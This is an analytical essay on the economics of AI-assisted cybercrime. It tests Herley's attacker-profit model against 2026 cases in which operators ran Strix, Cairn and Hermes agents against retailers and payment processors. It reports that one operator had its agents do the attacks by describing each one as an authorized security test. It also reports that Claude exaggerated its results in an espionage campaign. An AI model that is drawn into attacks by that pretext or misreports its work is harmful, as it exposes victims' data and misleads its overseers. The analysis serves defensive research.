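The last term is one-time work. A program with 10,000 users is usually easier to break into than one with ten million, but it isn't 1,000 times easier, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. Carlini and colleagues argue that AI models can already find simple weaknesses in rarely used programs, which would make small groups of users worth attacking.

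Cheaper discovery of vulnerabilities lowers only a one-time cost. The attacker still has to find the few people who use the program and would pay. It is sometimes easy to see from outside which software a firm runs, but usually hard to tell whether the firm would pay a ransom.

Agents could undermine the diversity result more directly. Herley assumes that each kind of attack requires a separate attempt at its own cost. An agent could instead examine a firm once and try whichever of the 20 weaknesses it finds, which would merge the 20 small groups back into one large one. If the examination costs no more than a single attempt did, the attacker again reaches 34% of viable targets. Firms that are safe only because their software or habits are unusual would lose the most.

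### What a limited budget does

An attacker who stops at the point that maximizes average profit can still run out of money. In Herley's example, a successful attack gains 1,000 times what each attack costs, and one target in 10,000 is viable. The best strategy then includes people with only a one-in-1,000 chance of being viable. At $20 per attack, a starting budget of $10,000 pays for 500 attacks, and at those odds the chance that all 500 fail is about 60%. The chance that 1,000 attacks all fail is still 37%. An attacker who has failed 1,000 times has lost $20,000, and the next success, worth $20,000, would only recover that. The attacker also can't tell whether the strategy is wrong or they have just been unlucky.

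A cautious attacker will therefore set a limit, *k*, on the average number of attacks between successes, and stop at

slope = ((1 − d) / d) × (1 / k).

An attacker who needs one success in every 20 attacks stops where the slope of the ROC curve is about 500, although profit is highest where the slope is about 10. If the area under the curve is 90%, stopping that early cuts the share of viable targets attacked from about 36% to 0.6%.

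Herley's example exaggerates the risk, because the one-in-1,000 chance of success applies only to the last and least promising people on the list. The average chance across everyone the attacker would approach before the best stopping point is closer to one in 410, so 500 attacks spread over that group have about a 30% chance of all failing. That chance is lower still if the attacker starts with the best prospects. The limit on *k* is also too strict if it applies to the last target. If the campaign as a whole must average one success in 20 attacks, the attacker can reach about 1.2% of viable targets, which is still only one-thirtieth as many as the most profitable strategy reaches.

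Budget limits should therefore matter most to newcomers and small crews. A group with savings can afford a run of failures, and so can a newcomer whose attempts are cheap. At 50 cents each, $10,000 pays for 20,000 attempts. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that all 20,000 fail is practically zero.

### Learning to spot rare victims

All these calculations assume the attacker knows how common viable targets are and how well the scores distinguish them from other targets. Attackers can learn this only from experience, and Herley thinks learning it is the hardest part of the business. The table shows how much this knowledge matters for a population of 200 million with 2,000 viable targets and a gain of 100 times the cost.

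| How often the attacker ranks a viable person above a non-viable one | Share of viable targets attacked | Number attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19% | about 4 |
| 95% | 3.52% | about 70 |
| 99% | 32.1% | about 640 |

An attacker might need hundreds of examples of viable victims to develop judgment at the 99% level. Where victims are common, an attacker soon collects that many, but even mediocre judgment is profitable there. Where they are rare, an attacker needs excellent judgment to find any, but can develop it only by finding many. Herley calls this a Catch-22. Doctors pool their records, but criminals compete with one another and so have little reason to share theirs.

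If one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the features used to pick targets have to be about 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest. By comparison, after decades of work on millions of patients, mammograms flag about 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of only 14.5.

Overconfident attackers can lose money. Herley imagines an attacker who believes they can tell targets apart 99% of the time, that one person in 1,000 is viable, and that the gain is 100 times the cost. The true figures are 90%, one in 10,000 and 20 times. Even if the attacker switches to the best strategy for the true figures, the gains are almost 7,000 times smaller than expected. If they keep choosing targets by their mistaken beliefs, they get back about six cents for every dollar they spend on failures.

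Cheap agents ease the Catch-22 because failed attempts also provide data. If one person in 100,000 is viable, an attacker choosing targets at random needs about 30 million attempts to find 300 viable victims. That costs $600 million at $20 per attempt and $1.5 million at five cents, roughly what Heiding and colleagues paid to write and send one AI-generated email. But five cents covers only the email, and an attacker learns whether a target was viable only after trying to get the money out. If that step still takes a person's time, the data will build up slowly no matter how cheap the first contact is.

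An AI model might also have useful judgment about targets, because it has learned from a vast amount of text about people and firms. The AI tool that Heiding and colleagues tested produced accurate profiles of its targets in 88% of cases. These profiles describe where someone works and what they care about, but the study did not test whether they predict who will lose money. The study's volunteers had also given their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, which made them easier to find than strangers.

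Herley assumed that looking someone up takes little effort compared with attacking them. This was plausible when an attack took hours. If agents make attacking someone as easy as looking them up, the attacker has no reason to research targets first and may as well attack everyone.

### One attacker

Herley's model has a single attacker. If there were two with the same costs and clues, both would pick the same 1,630 or so people in the table's second column, and nobody further down the list would be worth attacking. The two would split roughly one attacker's income unless the same people could be robbed twice. Some can be, since Herley notes that victims of a Nigerian scam may be easier prey for a follow-up fraud that offers to recover the lost money.

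If agents let many more people run attacks, crowding should reduce the return on each attack. Hughes and colleagues consider a hypothetical future in which criminals widely adopt mature agents. They expect immediate competition for resources in ransomware, botnet management and attacks that knock websites offline, and they think the market might become saturated. Attackers would then earn less, but their targets would face several attacks instead of one. An attacker with lower costs than the rest could also move on to less profitable targets whom nobody attacked before.

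### Equal gains

Herley's 2012 model gives every viable target the same *G*. His earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, considers targets with unequal *G*. It compares a spam campaign that earned about $2,800 from 350 million emails with an attacker who spends an hour on each person at the minimum wage. The spam advertised pills, and about eight in every 100 million emails led to a sale, so the campaign had about 28 buyers at $100 each. The targeted attacker reaches 386 people for $2,800 of labor and, at $100 per success, must succeed with 28 of them, or one in 14, to earn as much as the campaign.

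Personalized messages fool more people. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalized ones 72%. But an attacker who fools someone still has to make money from them. Mass attacks also lower the value of what is stolen, because thieves end up with more passwords than they can use, while an hour's work costs the same. Herley adds that looking for richer people works only if wealth is concentrated in a few hands and visible from outside.

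When takings differ between targets, an attacker should rank them by probability times takings. Suppose one firm has a 1% chance of paying $500,000 and another a 20% chance of paying $5,000. On average the first is worth $5,000 and the second $1,000, so an attacker who spends $2,000 per firm should attack only the first. At $500 per firm, both are worth attacking. A model with the same *G* for every target would rank them by probability alone. The model of Heiding and colleagues allows takings to differ from person to person, but their estimates use $136 for everyone and assume that richer people are neither easier nor harder to fool.

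Agents challenge this assumption the most because they may be able to tailor the threat to each victim. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* describes an attacker who wants the largest total profit from a varied population and accepts a low chance of success on each attempt.

To test whether software could find what is valuable to a particular victim, Carlini and colleagues ran AI models on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A standard scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. An AI model found over 600, and more than 95% were correct. Scanning all the emails cost $1.50 with the standard tool and roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest AI models of 2025. The researchers calculated that the AI model was more profitable to use than the standard tool if a password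 was worth more than 40 cents.

So after a break-in, an agent can find valuable information that the attacker couldn't see beforehand. This doesn't help the attacker choose whom to break into, but it raises the average takings per victim, so attacks can be profitable even when a smaller share of targets is valuable. The size of the increase depends on whether the attacker can turn the information into money, which the Enron experiment did not test.

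### Fixed defenses and equal failures

In Herley's model, the density and the cost stay constant while the attacker works. In practice, people warn each other and firms fix weaknesses. Heiding and colleagues say the large profits they estimate may hold only in the short run, before potential victims adapt. Agents work fast, so an attacker using them may get through the list before warnings spread. But a campaign large enough to collect good data on victims is also large enough for defenders to notice.

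The model also assigns the attacker the same loss for every failure. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption in a mathematical model of fraud by conversation. The scammer doesn't know whether they are talking to a real victim or a defender's software posing as one. After each reply, which can be reassuring, ambiguous or suspicious, the scammer updates their estimate of which it is and decides whether to press on, test the other side, stall or leave. Sending payment details to a decoy is worse for the scammer than leaving a real victim and losing a payment, because the defender can report the account that was supposed to receive the money.

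A failure therefore costs the scammer more the later it comes. An agent can make the labor of a long conversation nearly free, but that doesn't reduce the cost of replacing a lost bank account. If lost accounts make up most of *C*, automating the conversation lowers the cost of a failure by much less than the hours saved would suggest. Satyam and colleagues' results come from simulations, which show how the incentives work, but an analyst would still need data on how many accounts real scammers lose and what it costs to replace them.

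## Estimating what an attack earns after the money is moved

The gain *G* in the profit condition is money that the attacker can spend, and hardly any published figure measures it. Most measure what victims lost, or what reached a criminal's account before the criminal paid anyone else. An analyst can get from those figures to *G* with

V = S × r × k, and G = V − C.

Here *S* is the amount that leaves the victim's account, *r* is the share that banks and police fail to recover, *k* is the share the attacker keeps after paying partners, mules and launderers, and *C* is the marginal cost of the attempt.

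Suppose a thief transfers $5,000 out of a bank account. Banks recover 70% of such transfers on average, and the people who move the rest keep 40% of it, so V is 5,000 × 0.3 × 0.6 = $900. If each attempt costs $50, the thief breaks even when one target in 18 is viable. Using the full $5,000 would put the break-even point at one in 100. The chance of a reversal should go into either *r* or the density of viable targets, since counting it in both would make the crime look less profitable than it is.

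The value of *k* depends on whose decision the analyst wants to predict. If a ransomware group keeps 20% of a ransom and passes 80% to the affiliate who broke in, the affiliate weighs that 80%, minus laundering fees, against the cost of one more break-in. A group that pays its hackers a wage weighs the whole ransom, minus the same fees, against that wage.

### Counting a spammer's sales

The spam campaign that Herley compared with a targeted attacker is one of the few crimes whose revenue researchers have measured from inside the operation. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied Storm, a botnet that sent spam. Storm's master servers passed instructions through infected machines that acted as relays. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the messages they carried, so people who clicked reached harmless copies of the criminals' websites. In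 26 days, the machines behind those relays sent almost 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy. Only 28 people reached the purchase page, with orders worth $2,731.88.

The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm, which implies that the whole network brought in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was running. At the higher rate, a year of continuous spam would bring in about $3.5 million. That estimate rests on only 28 orders, so chance alone gives a range of roughly $2.3 million to $5.1 million a year, and the figure would be lower if some buyers gave up before paying. One widely quoted expert had said that Storm earned "millions and millions of dollars every day."

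Profit was lower still, because online pharmacies paid spammers a commission of 40% to 50%, which leaves about $1.75 million a year. Hired spammers charged just under $80 per million emails, so this campaign would have cost over $25,000 to send and earned about $1,400 in commission. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably advertising for themselves, for roughly what it costs to employ two or three good programmers. If so, the labor was almost all one-time work, and *C* was close to zero.

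A sequel, *Show Me the Money* (2011), estimated sales from order numbers, which online shops often assign in sequence. The researchers placed two orders some time apart and took the difference between their numbers as the count of sales in between. The study, which Herley cites as the most detailed examination of spam, put the revenue of all the world's spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year.

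### Why victims' losses overstate criminals' income

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separated criminals' revenue from victims' losses and from spending on defense. The botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam. The paper estimated annual worldwide revenue at $10 million for "stranded traveler" email scams and $97 million for fake antivirus software. The 2019 update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found that payment fraud cost the typical citizen tens of dollars a year, while the newer, purely computer-based crimes cost only tens of cents.

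Losses and income differ for individual crimes too. A firm that rebuilds its network after a ransomware attack may lose millions in consulting fees and missed sales, none of which goes to the attacker. Occasionally the criminal's income exceeds the reported loss, as when a thief keeps stolen money but the bank refunds the customer, who then reports no loss.

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) describes how a single false answer can inflate a survey's estimate of losses. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people about their losses and scales the answers up to a population of 200 million. Each respondent then represents 200,000 people, so one who wrongly claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. Errors in the other direction can't offset this, because nobody can report a loss below zero. If ten of the 1,000 were really victims, all 1,000 could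 overstate their losses, but only those ten could understate them. An analyst who has the raw answers can check for this problem by removing the largest one and recalculating the total. If the total falls by half, half of the estimate came from one person's answer.

Police figures, by contrast, are too low, because many victims never come forward. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) attributes much of this to shame and the fear of judgment. It cites an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry group, that fraud cost the world $442 billion in 2025, or about $54 for every person on Earth. It also gives the losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which were $16.6 billion, or about $49 for every American. The average person has far less money to lose than the average American, so either most American victims never report their losses or the global estimate is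 too high. Both are probably true, and neither number is a usable *S* for a particular kind of attack.

### Adding up cryptocurrency payments

Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a public blockchain, so analysts can measure criminal revenue without asking victims, by adding up the money that reached wallets linked to criminals. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that scams received at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Burns Koven heads cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, which traces such payments, and expects the figure to pass $17 billion as the company identifies more wallets.

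These revisions affect comparisons between years. Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $9.9 billion and has since raised it to $12 billion, according to its analysis in Asia Times. The first estimate for 2025 is 41% higher than the first estimate for 2024, but 17% higher than the revised one. Comparing first estimates is fairer, as long as Chainalysis finds missing wallets at a steady rate.

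In the same analysis, the average scam payment was $782 in 2024 and $2,764 in 2025. Dividing the totals by these averages suggests about 15 million payments in 2024 and five or six million in 2025. If the averages and totals cover the same payments, scammers earned more in 2025 by taking larger sums, not by collecting from more people. One victim may pay several times, so $2,764 is an estimate of *S* per payment and is probably too low per victim. But wallet totals are gross, so they overstate what investment fraudsters keep, because these fraudsters often return a victim's first deposit with a fake profit to encourage a larger one.

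### Moving money out of a bank account

Bank account theft is the clearest case in which cashing out, rather than work at the keyboard, limits the number of crimes. A thief who has a password can order a transfer, but the bank will reverse it when it discovers the fraud. The thief therefore sends the money to a mule, who forwards it through an irreversible channel, such as a cash-transfer service. When the bank reverses the original transfer, the mule owes the money.

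In a hypothetical example, a crew recruits ten money mules a week, and each can forward two transfers of $3,000 before payments start to bounce. The crew can empty 20 accounts a week whether it has 1,000 stolen passwords or a million. An AI agent that doubled the number of stolen passwords would not increase the crew's income.

The prices of stolen passwords support this explanation. If passwords were scarce and cashing out were easy, buyers would bid up the price of a password until it approached the amount in the account. Herley reported prices of less than a penny per dollar in the account, so access to $10,000 costs less than $100. These reports are anecdotal, and prices could also be low because buyers can't check a password before paying and many are useless. Infected computers are cheap too. Criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand for those in rich countries, or at most 18 cents each.

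A more recent case supports the same conclusion. Lighthouse sold ready-made phishing sites to criminals, including those who texted Americans about unpaid road tolls. It received just over $1.5 million in cryptocurrency in three years, Asia Times reported, while a lawsuit by Google alleges that the toll scams took $1 billion over three years. If both figures are right, the seller of the attack software earned about 0.15% of the proceeds. According to Gary Warner of the security company DarkTower, quoted in the article, thieves loaded the stolen cards onto phones, and networks of shoppers around the world used them to buy luxury goods and electronics for resale. This method requires people who can shop in person.

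The $1 billion should not be used to estimate *S*. Dividing it by the million victims reported in the article gives $1,000 each, but Burns Koven called them only "potential victims" in testimony.

### What ransom and cryptocurrency changed

Ransomware avoids most of these problems. A criminal who locks a firm's records can sell them back to the firm instead of having to find another buyer. The victim sends the money, so no bank discovers an unauthorized transfer, and payment in cryptocurrency is hard to reverse. In the formula, *r* rises toward one, and the attacker needs no mule to receive the money. Herley wrote before these payments became common and mentioned ransomware only as another possible strategy that worked best on people without good backups. Scams that persuade victims to buy and send cryptocurrency have the same advantage.

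The criminal still has to turn the cryptocurrency into money that exchanges and banks will accept, but can now pay specialists to do it. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* quotes a Chainalysis estimate that Chinese-language laundering networks handled over $16 billion in 2025, about $44 million a day. It also quotes an estimate of more than $100 billion from the tracing company TRM. Because these estimates differ sixfold, we can't use them to tell how much spare capacity the networks have.

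The crackdown on Huione is more informative. Huione ran the largest marketplace where launderers advertised to scammers, until the US Treasury cut it off from the American financial system. Burns Koven says its vendors carried on elsewhere, "their operations largely uninterrupted." If scammers can replace a launderer that easily, laundering reduces *k* through its fees but doesn't cap the number of victims. Seizures also reduce *r*. In 2025 American authorities moved to seize more than $15 billion in one case against an alleged operator of Cambodian scam compounds, about as much as all known cryptocurrency scams took in that year.

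Another Chainalysis finding suggests that human work still limits these scams. Romance-baiting revenue drops noticeably in the week of Chinese New Year, after adjusting for trend and season. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that scams were limited by the need for staff who could hold a conversation for weeks in the victim's language, and that AI tools have removed this limit. The holiday dip fits that argument, but launderers presumably take the week off too. An analyst could separate the two explanations by checking whether the dip is smaller at operations that buy AI chat software.

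### Crowding and the criminal's income

Every estimate so far describes what criminals earned when attacks took a certain amount of work. If agents make the work cheaper, more people will attack the same victims, and *G* will change. Herley and Florêncio made this argument about phishing in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), comparing phishers to fishermen in waters open to anyone. Each newcomer reduces the others' catch, and people keep arriving until the average phisher earns no more than they could in other work.

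Suppose victims of a phishing scam lose a total of $100,000 a month, and running the scam costs each phisher $2,000 a month, including the value of their time. Ten phishers would take $10,000 each, which attracts others until 50 phishers take $2,000 each and just cover their costs. If an AI agent cuts the monthly cost to $200, 500 phishers can break even. Their total income is still $100,000, but the public receives ten times as many attacks. The extra attacks can also reduce that total, because people who see many fraudulent messages become harder to fool and banks tighten their checks.

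Attack volume can therefore rise tenfold while the money lost stays the same, so steady losses do not prove that agents have had no effect. This argument depends on newcomers competing for the same victims. Agents that reach small firms, or people who speak languages few fraudsters know, would increase total losses. The argument also depends on easy entry at every stage. If phishing is easy to start but trustworthy launderers are hard to find, the launderers will raise their fees and collect most of the profit.

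### Where "4.5 times more profitable" comes from

In March 2026, INTERPOL announced that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods" (INTERPOL, 2026). Its full assessment cites Chainalysis's January analysis of cryptocurrency scams as the source of the figure. Burns Koven presented the same comparison to the Senate committee a day after Chainalysis published it.

Chainalysis found that scams whose wallets had paid Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and language models, took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams without such payments. This ratio compares revenue, before deducting the costs of wages, software or laundering, and covers only cryptocurrency scams. INTERPOL restated it as a claim about the profits of fraud in general.

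The comparison also can't be used to measure what AI added. Burns Koven told the committee that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which don't appear on the blockchain, so the group without AI includes some that use it. That would make the true difference larger than it looks. But large operations are also more likely to buy tools of every kind, which probably biases the comparison much more in the other direction. By the same method, scams that bought phishing kits earned 688 times as much as regular ones, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk earned 238 times as much. Some of the kits probably cost under $500, and a purchase that small can't plausibly explain such a large difference in income.

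Operations linked to AI sellers received 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the others, and their median daily revenue was $4,838, against $518. Both ratios are about nine, so these operations seem to have earned more by collecting more payments, not larger ones. The Next Web concluded that they were reaching more people and persuading a larger share of them, but nobody counted how many people they approached.

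An analyst should leave the 4.5 out of *G*. A better test would track individual scams and compare the change in each one's revenue after its first payment to an AI seller with the change at similar scams that never paid one.

### Which parts of cashing out agents can do

Agents can already do some of the work after a break-in. INTERPOL, drawing on a case Anthropic described in August 2025, says agents have picked out high-value data, calculated ransom amounts from victims' finances and written the ransom notes. It also reports that criminal marketplaces sell kits for faking a person's identity, which criminals use to get past identity checks. The kits include a generated video likeness, a cloned voice and biometric data. A crew that can open bank accounts with such a kit may need fewer money mules.

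Other tasks need a person present. INTERPOL describes a South American gang that moved victims' phone numbers to its own devices to intercept bank codes and ordered new credit cards in their names. A technician forged fingerprints with laser equipment, and shopkeepers turned the cards into money through purchases. Software could have written the gang's messages, but the rest required equipment, premises and people willing to risk prison.

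| Task | What it needs | What an agent can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting stolen data | Reading time | Most of it |
| Setting and negotiating a ransom | Reading and writing time | Most of it |
| Recruiting mules | Messages, and people willing to lend their accounts | The messages |
| Opening accounts | An identity that passes the bank's checks | Part of it, with faked documents and faces |
| Buying goods with stolen cards | Shoppers or cooperative shopkeepers | Very little |
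| Laundering cryptocurrency | Wallets, and someone who will exchange the money | Routing payments, but not finding a trustworthy buyer |

The entries in the last column are judgments, because nobody has published a measurement of how many hours of cash-out work agents save. They suggest that agents will do more for ransomware crews than for people who steal from bank accounts.

### Adding the limit to the estimate

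If every victim pays the same, the number of attacks worth making in a week is the smaller of

H / h and K / s,

where *H* is the crew's working hours, *h* is the human attention per target, *K* is the number of successes it can cash out and *s* is the share of attacks that succeed. For the crew of four in the opening example, once software helps, the first is 160 / 2 = 80 and the second is 3 / 0.2 = 15, so laundering sets the limit.

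The answer changes if some firms pay much more than others. Suppose one firm in 16 would pay $200,000 and the rest $20,000. With 15 attacks, the crew has three successes, worth about $94,000 on average. With 80 attacks, it has 16 successes and can pursue the best three, which brings in $240,000 in a week when one of the 16 is a large payer. So the crew has a reason to make all 80 attacks even though it can cash out no more payments than before, provided it can tell which firms will pay most. An agent may be able to do this by reading the stolen files. The advantage largely disappears if the launderer limits the amount of money per week instead of the number of payments.

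Falling prices for stolen passwords, large stocks of unused ones and rising laundering fees suggest that attackers are limited by how much they can cash out. If laundering fees stay level while scam revenue grows, launderers are keeping up, and the hours an agent saves are more likely to lead to more victims.

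## Measuring how much human work AI agents remove

The hours counted earlier are for attacks that people carried out themselves, so measuring how many of those hours agents have removed requires the same count for attacks that agents carry out. In 2026, security companies got hold of several criminals' servers, which held the instructions the criminals had typed and the bills they had paid. These records concern real victims but may leave out failures. Researchers have also tested agents on simulated networks and on volunteers, where they can count every failure, but these tests stop before any money moves.

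### One operator and hundreds of online shops

The fullest record comes from Gambit Security, which obtained the server one criminal was using to attack online retailers. *Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs the campaign from the server's contents. The campaign began in July 2026 and was still running when Gambit published its findings on 22 September. The criminal was after payment cards, and Gambit counted at least 600,000 unexpired ones, all from two companies.

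The operator used three open-source programs that connect AI models to tools. Strix searched for weaknesses. Cairn took a target and an objective and worked for hours until it succeeded, ran out of time or was stopped by the operator. The operator typed instructions to Hermes, which launched and steered the attacks. The operator bought access to the models through OpenRouter, which resells models from many developers.

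Between 23 and 31 August, Strix ran 146 times against 138 machines. The runs added up to 633 hours but took 195 hours of clock time, so on average more than three were going at once. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 Cairn projects, and the agents compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. They usually got in within a day, often within a few hours.

The operator typed 1,951 prompts in 260 sessions over the campaign, about 7.5 per session. Sela estimates only a few prompts per target. Most were one-line instructions in Chinese to start an attack or take a particular next step. In some, the operator asked for the agent's judgment, such as whether a report on a target contained "anything worth doing" or whether code planted on a website would be noticeable. The operator still decided which openings deserved more effort and how much risk of discovery to accept.

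The total cost is less certain than the prompt count. OpenRouter's balance page showed $7,005.71 spent over the four weeks to 25 August. The operator then ran for three more weeks at about twice the daily number of model calls, and Sela estimates the total at $12,000 to $18,000. If each call had cost the same as before, the last three weeks would have added about $10,500, bringing the total close to $18,000. A total near $12,000 would mean that the later calls were much cheaper.

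The $25 per company reported in headlines matches the operator's own cost review, which found a mean of $25.46 over 101 completed scans, with a range from $3.13 to $79.31. But a scan only looks for weaknesses. At that mean, all 146 runs in late August would have cost about $3,700, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the campaign's cost. Most of the money must have gone to other work, such as breaking in and directing the agents.

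Based on the total, the operator spent an estimated $5,000 to $11,000 in the three weeks after 25 August, or roughly $240 to $520 a day. At that rate, the six days in September cost $1,400 to $3,100, or about $50 to $115 for each of the 27 companies breached. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out any scans of those companies before 10 September.

### Turning prompts into hours

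Nobody timed the operator, so any estimate of the hours worked depends on how long each prompt is assumed to have taken. If each took one minute, enough to type a line, the 1,951 prompts would have taken about 33 hours. At five minutes each, which leaves time to read what the agent has found, they would have taken about 163 hours. The period the prompts cover isn't stated, but if they cover the seven weeks of recorded spending, the operator worked about five to 23 hours a week.

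Sela also gives the number of targeted retailers only as "hundreds." With 300, the operator would have spent 6.5 to 33 minutes on each, and with 600, three to 16 minutes. The email hijackers in Google's study needed an estimated 6.5 to 20.5 minutes per account, so this operator gave a whole company about as much attention as a hijacker gave one person's mailbox.

At the $11 an hour that Conti paid, 33 minutes of work costs $6 and 6.5 minutes costs $1.20, both far below the price of a scan. Model fees, not labor, were the largest part of this operator's marginal cost per target.

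The estimate leaves out the work of preparing Hermes's 121 "skills", which are stored instructions for particular tasks. Of these, 78 were for attacks. Preparing them was one-time work, though Hermes can write and edit skills itself. The prompts also don't cover the time the operator spent watching without typing, or the work of selling 600,000 card records. The estimate therefore mainly covers the work of breaking in and operating inside the compromised systems.

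### What the server could not show

Gambit could study only 48 of the 105 projects, because the other 57 had been deleted from the server. If each project had its own target, 27 successes in 105 projects is a rate of 26%. If all 27 came from the surviving 48 and every deleted project had also succeeded, the rate would be 80%. An operator might delete failures to tidy up or successes to hide them, so the deletions could bias the estimate in either direction.

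Some of the successes also rest on the agents' own accounts. Gambit confirmed many of these accounts by checking them against stolen files on the server and card skimmers (code that copies card details as customers type them) on live websites. It accepted others where the logs also recorded a victim's server responding as expected. Even the confirmed counts depend on what is included. Gambit's summary lists skimmers on the websites of five companies, while Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, reports them at 19 named victims and on more than 100 other sites.

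The lack of supervision harmed some victims, including a bicycle retailer, because the agents' cleanup routines, which were supposed to hide traces of the attack, destroyed their data. Extortionists need the data intact to sell it back to its owner, so they may need to watch the agents more closely than card thieves do.

### More than 1,200 websites for about $5,000

Gambit's report prompted Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, to search the web for Cairn control panels that their owners had left open to anyone. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 that probably belonged to criminals. One Chinese-speaking group appeared to own 14 of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against shops and payment systems.

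*How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, Reuters, 2026) examined the same activity and identified victims. From 25 September, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks and got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker's instructions outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours.

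Here the human work barely depended on the number of targets. Snorre found that the group generated many of its tasks automatically, and that software had already confirmed that the listed shops accepted orders. Cairn lets a person add hints while the agents work, so someone may have supervised them to some extent. But even if the hacker spent 40 hours setting up and watching the panels, that comes to two minutes per website. In the formula for total hours, most of this work has moved from the per-target term *h* to the per-campaign term *c*.

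NorForge's estimate of $50 per breach is uncertain. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), NorForge estimated that each project cost about $5, including projects that failed or stopped early, and that about 10% succeeded. It could not see how many tokens the agents had used, and different groups disagreed on when a project was complete. At $10 per project and a 5% success rate, a breach would cost $200. At $3 and 15%, it would cost $20.

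Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) that agents can work around the clock at a fraction of the cost of human attackers. A rough calculation supports this. A person on Conti's pay who spent 23 hours on one website would cost about $250, and at a 10% success rate the failed attempts would cost far more. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage if a skilled person would have given up on hopeless sites sooner or found the weakness faster.

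However, the breaches in this campaign were often minor. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, told Reuters that the hackers had reached a separate site with only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a website that an outside vendor operated, and Deere had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Snorre thinks the group wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from later. So the $50 bought a chance to make money, and the hacker still had to find out which breaches were worth anything.

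### Payment companies at $3 a scan

SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (30 November 2026) described a third open server. An operator had used Strix and Cairn to steal 737,793 card numbers. About 400,000 of the cards had not expired, and 184,965 came with their security codes.

This operator did more to choose targets than the other two. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), the operator screened 188 merchants' websites to find which payment companies handled their customers' full card numbers. Strix then assessed 26 payment and affiliate providers in 28 runs between 17 and 25 November. One payment company holds card numbers from many shops' customers, so targeting these companies raised the number of cards each successful attack could yield.

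Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* that each assessment needed a single prompt, which described the work as an authorized security test. The operator paid $75.77 for 24 of the 28 runs, or $3.16 each. The 28 runs used 7.44 billion tokens, an average of 266 million. If the 24 billed runs used a typical number of tokens, the operator paid just over one cent per million. The price is probably this low because an agent rereads the same text at every step, and sellers charge much less for repeated text.

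The cost of a success again differs from the cost of a scan. Bureau of AI's *Hackers used Strix and Cairn AI tools to breach payment providers* (2026) puts the operator's payments to OpenRouter at $230.03 and the number of compromised organizations at eight. The same $230 can be divided in several ways:

- Per scan, using only the 24 billed runs: $3.16
- Per provider targeted: $8.85
- Per organization compromised: about $29
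- Per processor that lost card data: about $77

The last figure is about 24 times the first. It may still be too low, because the last four runs used a different model from another source, and SOCRadar has only medium confidence that Cairn carried out the thefts. SOCRadar's researchers worked entirely from files on the attacker's server. Unusually, those files record a failure. The operator generated about 130 million username and password pairs for payment and betting sites, but the surviving logs show no successful login.

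The operator still had to turn the card numbers into money. SOCRadar found the cards packaged in a format that card shops use, which suggests a plan to sell them, but had not seen them for sale. Without a sale price, it is unclear whether the operator could recover the $230 spent.

### Where people still made the decisions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organizations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. They approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take.

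If AI took over 80% to 90% of the hours, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. But Anthropic measured the share of work, which may differ from the share of time. An agent can make thousands of requests while a person spends an afternoon on one decision. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that didn't work, so people had to check them. The attackers were spying, so the profit condition doesn't apply, but the division of labor is still useful evidence.

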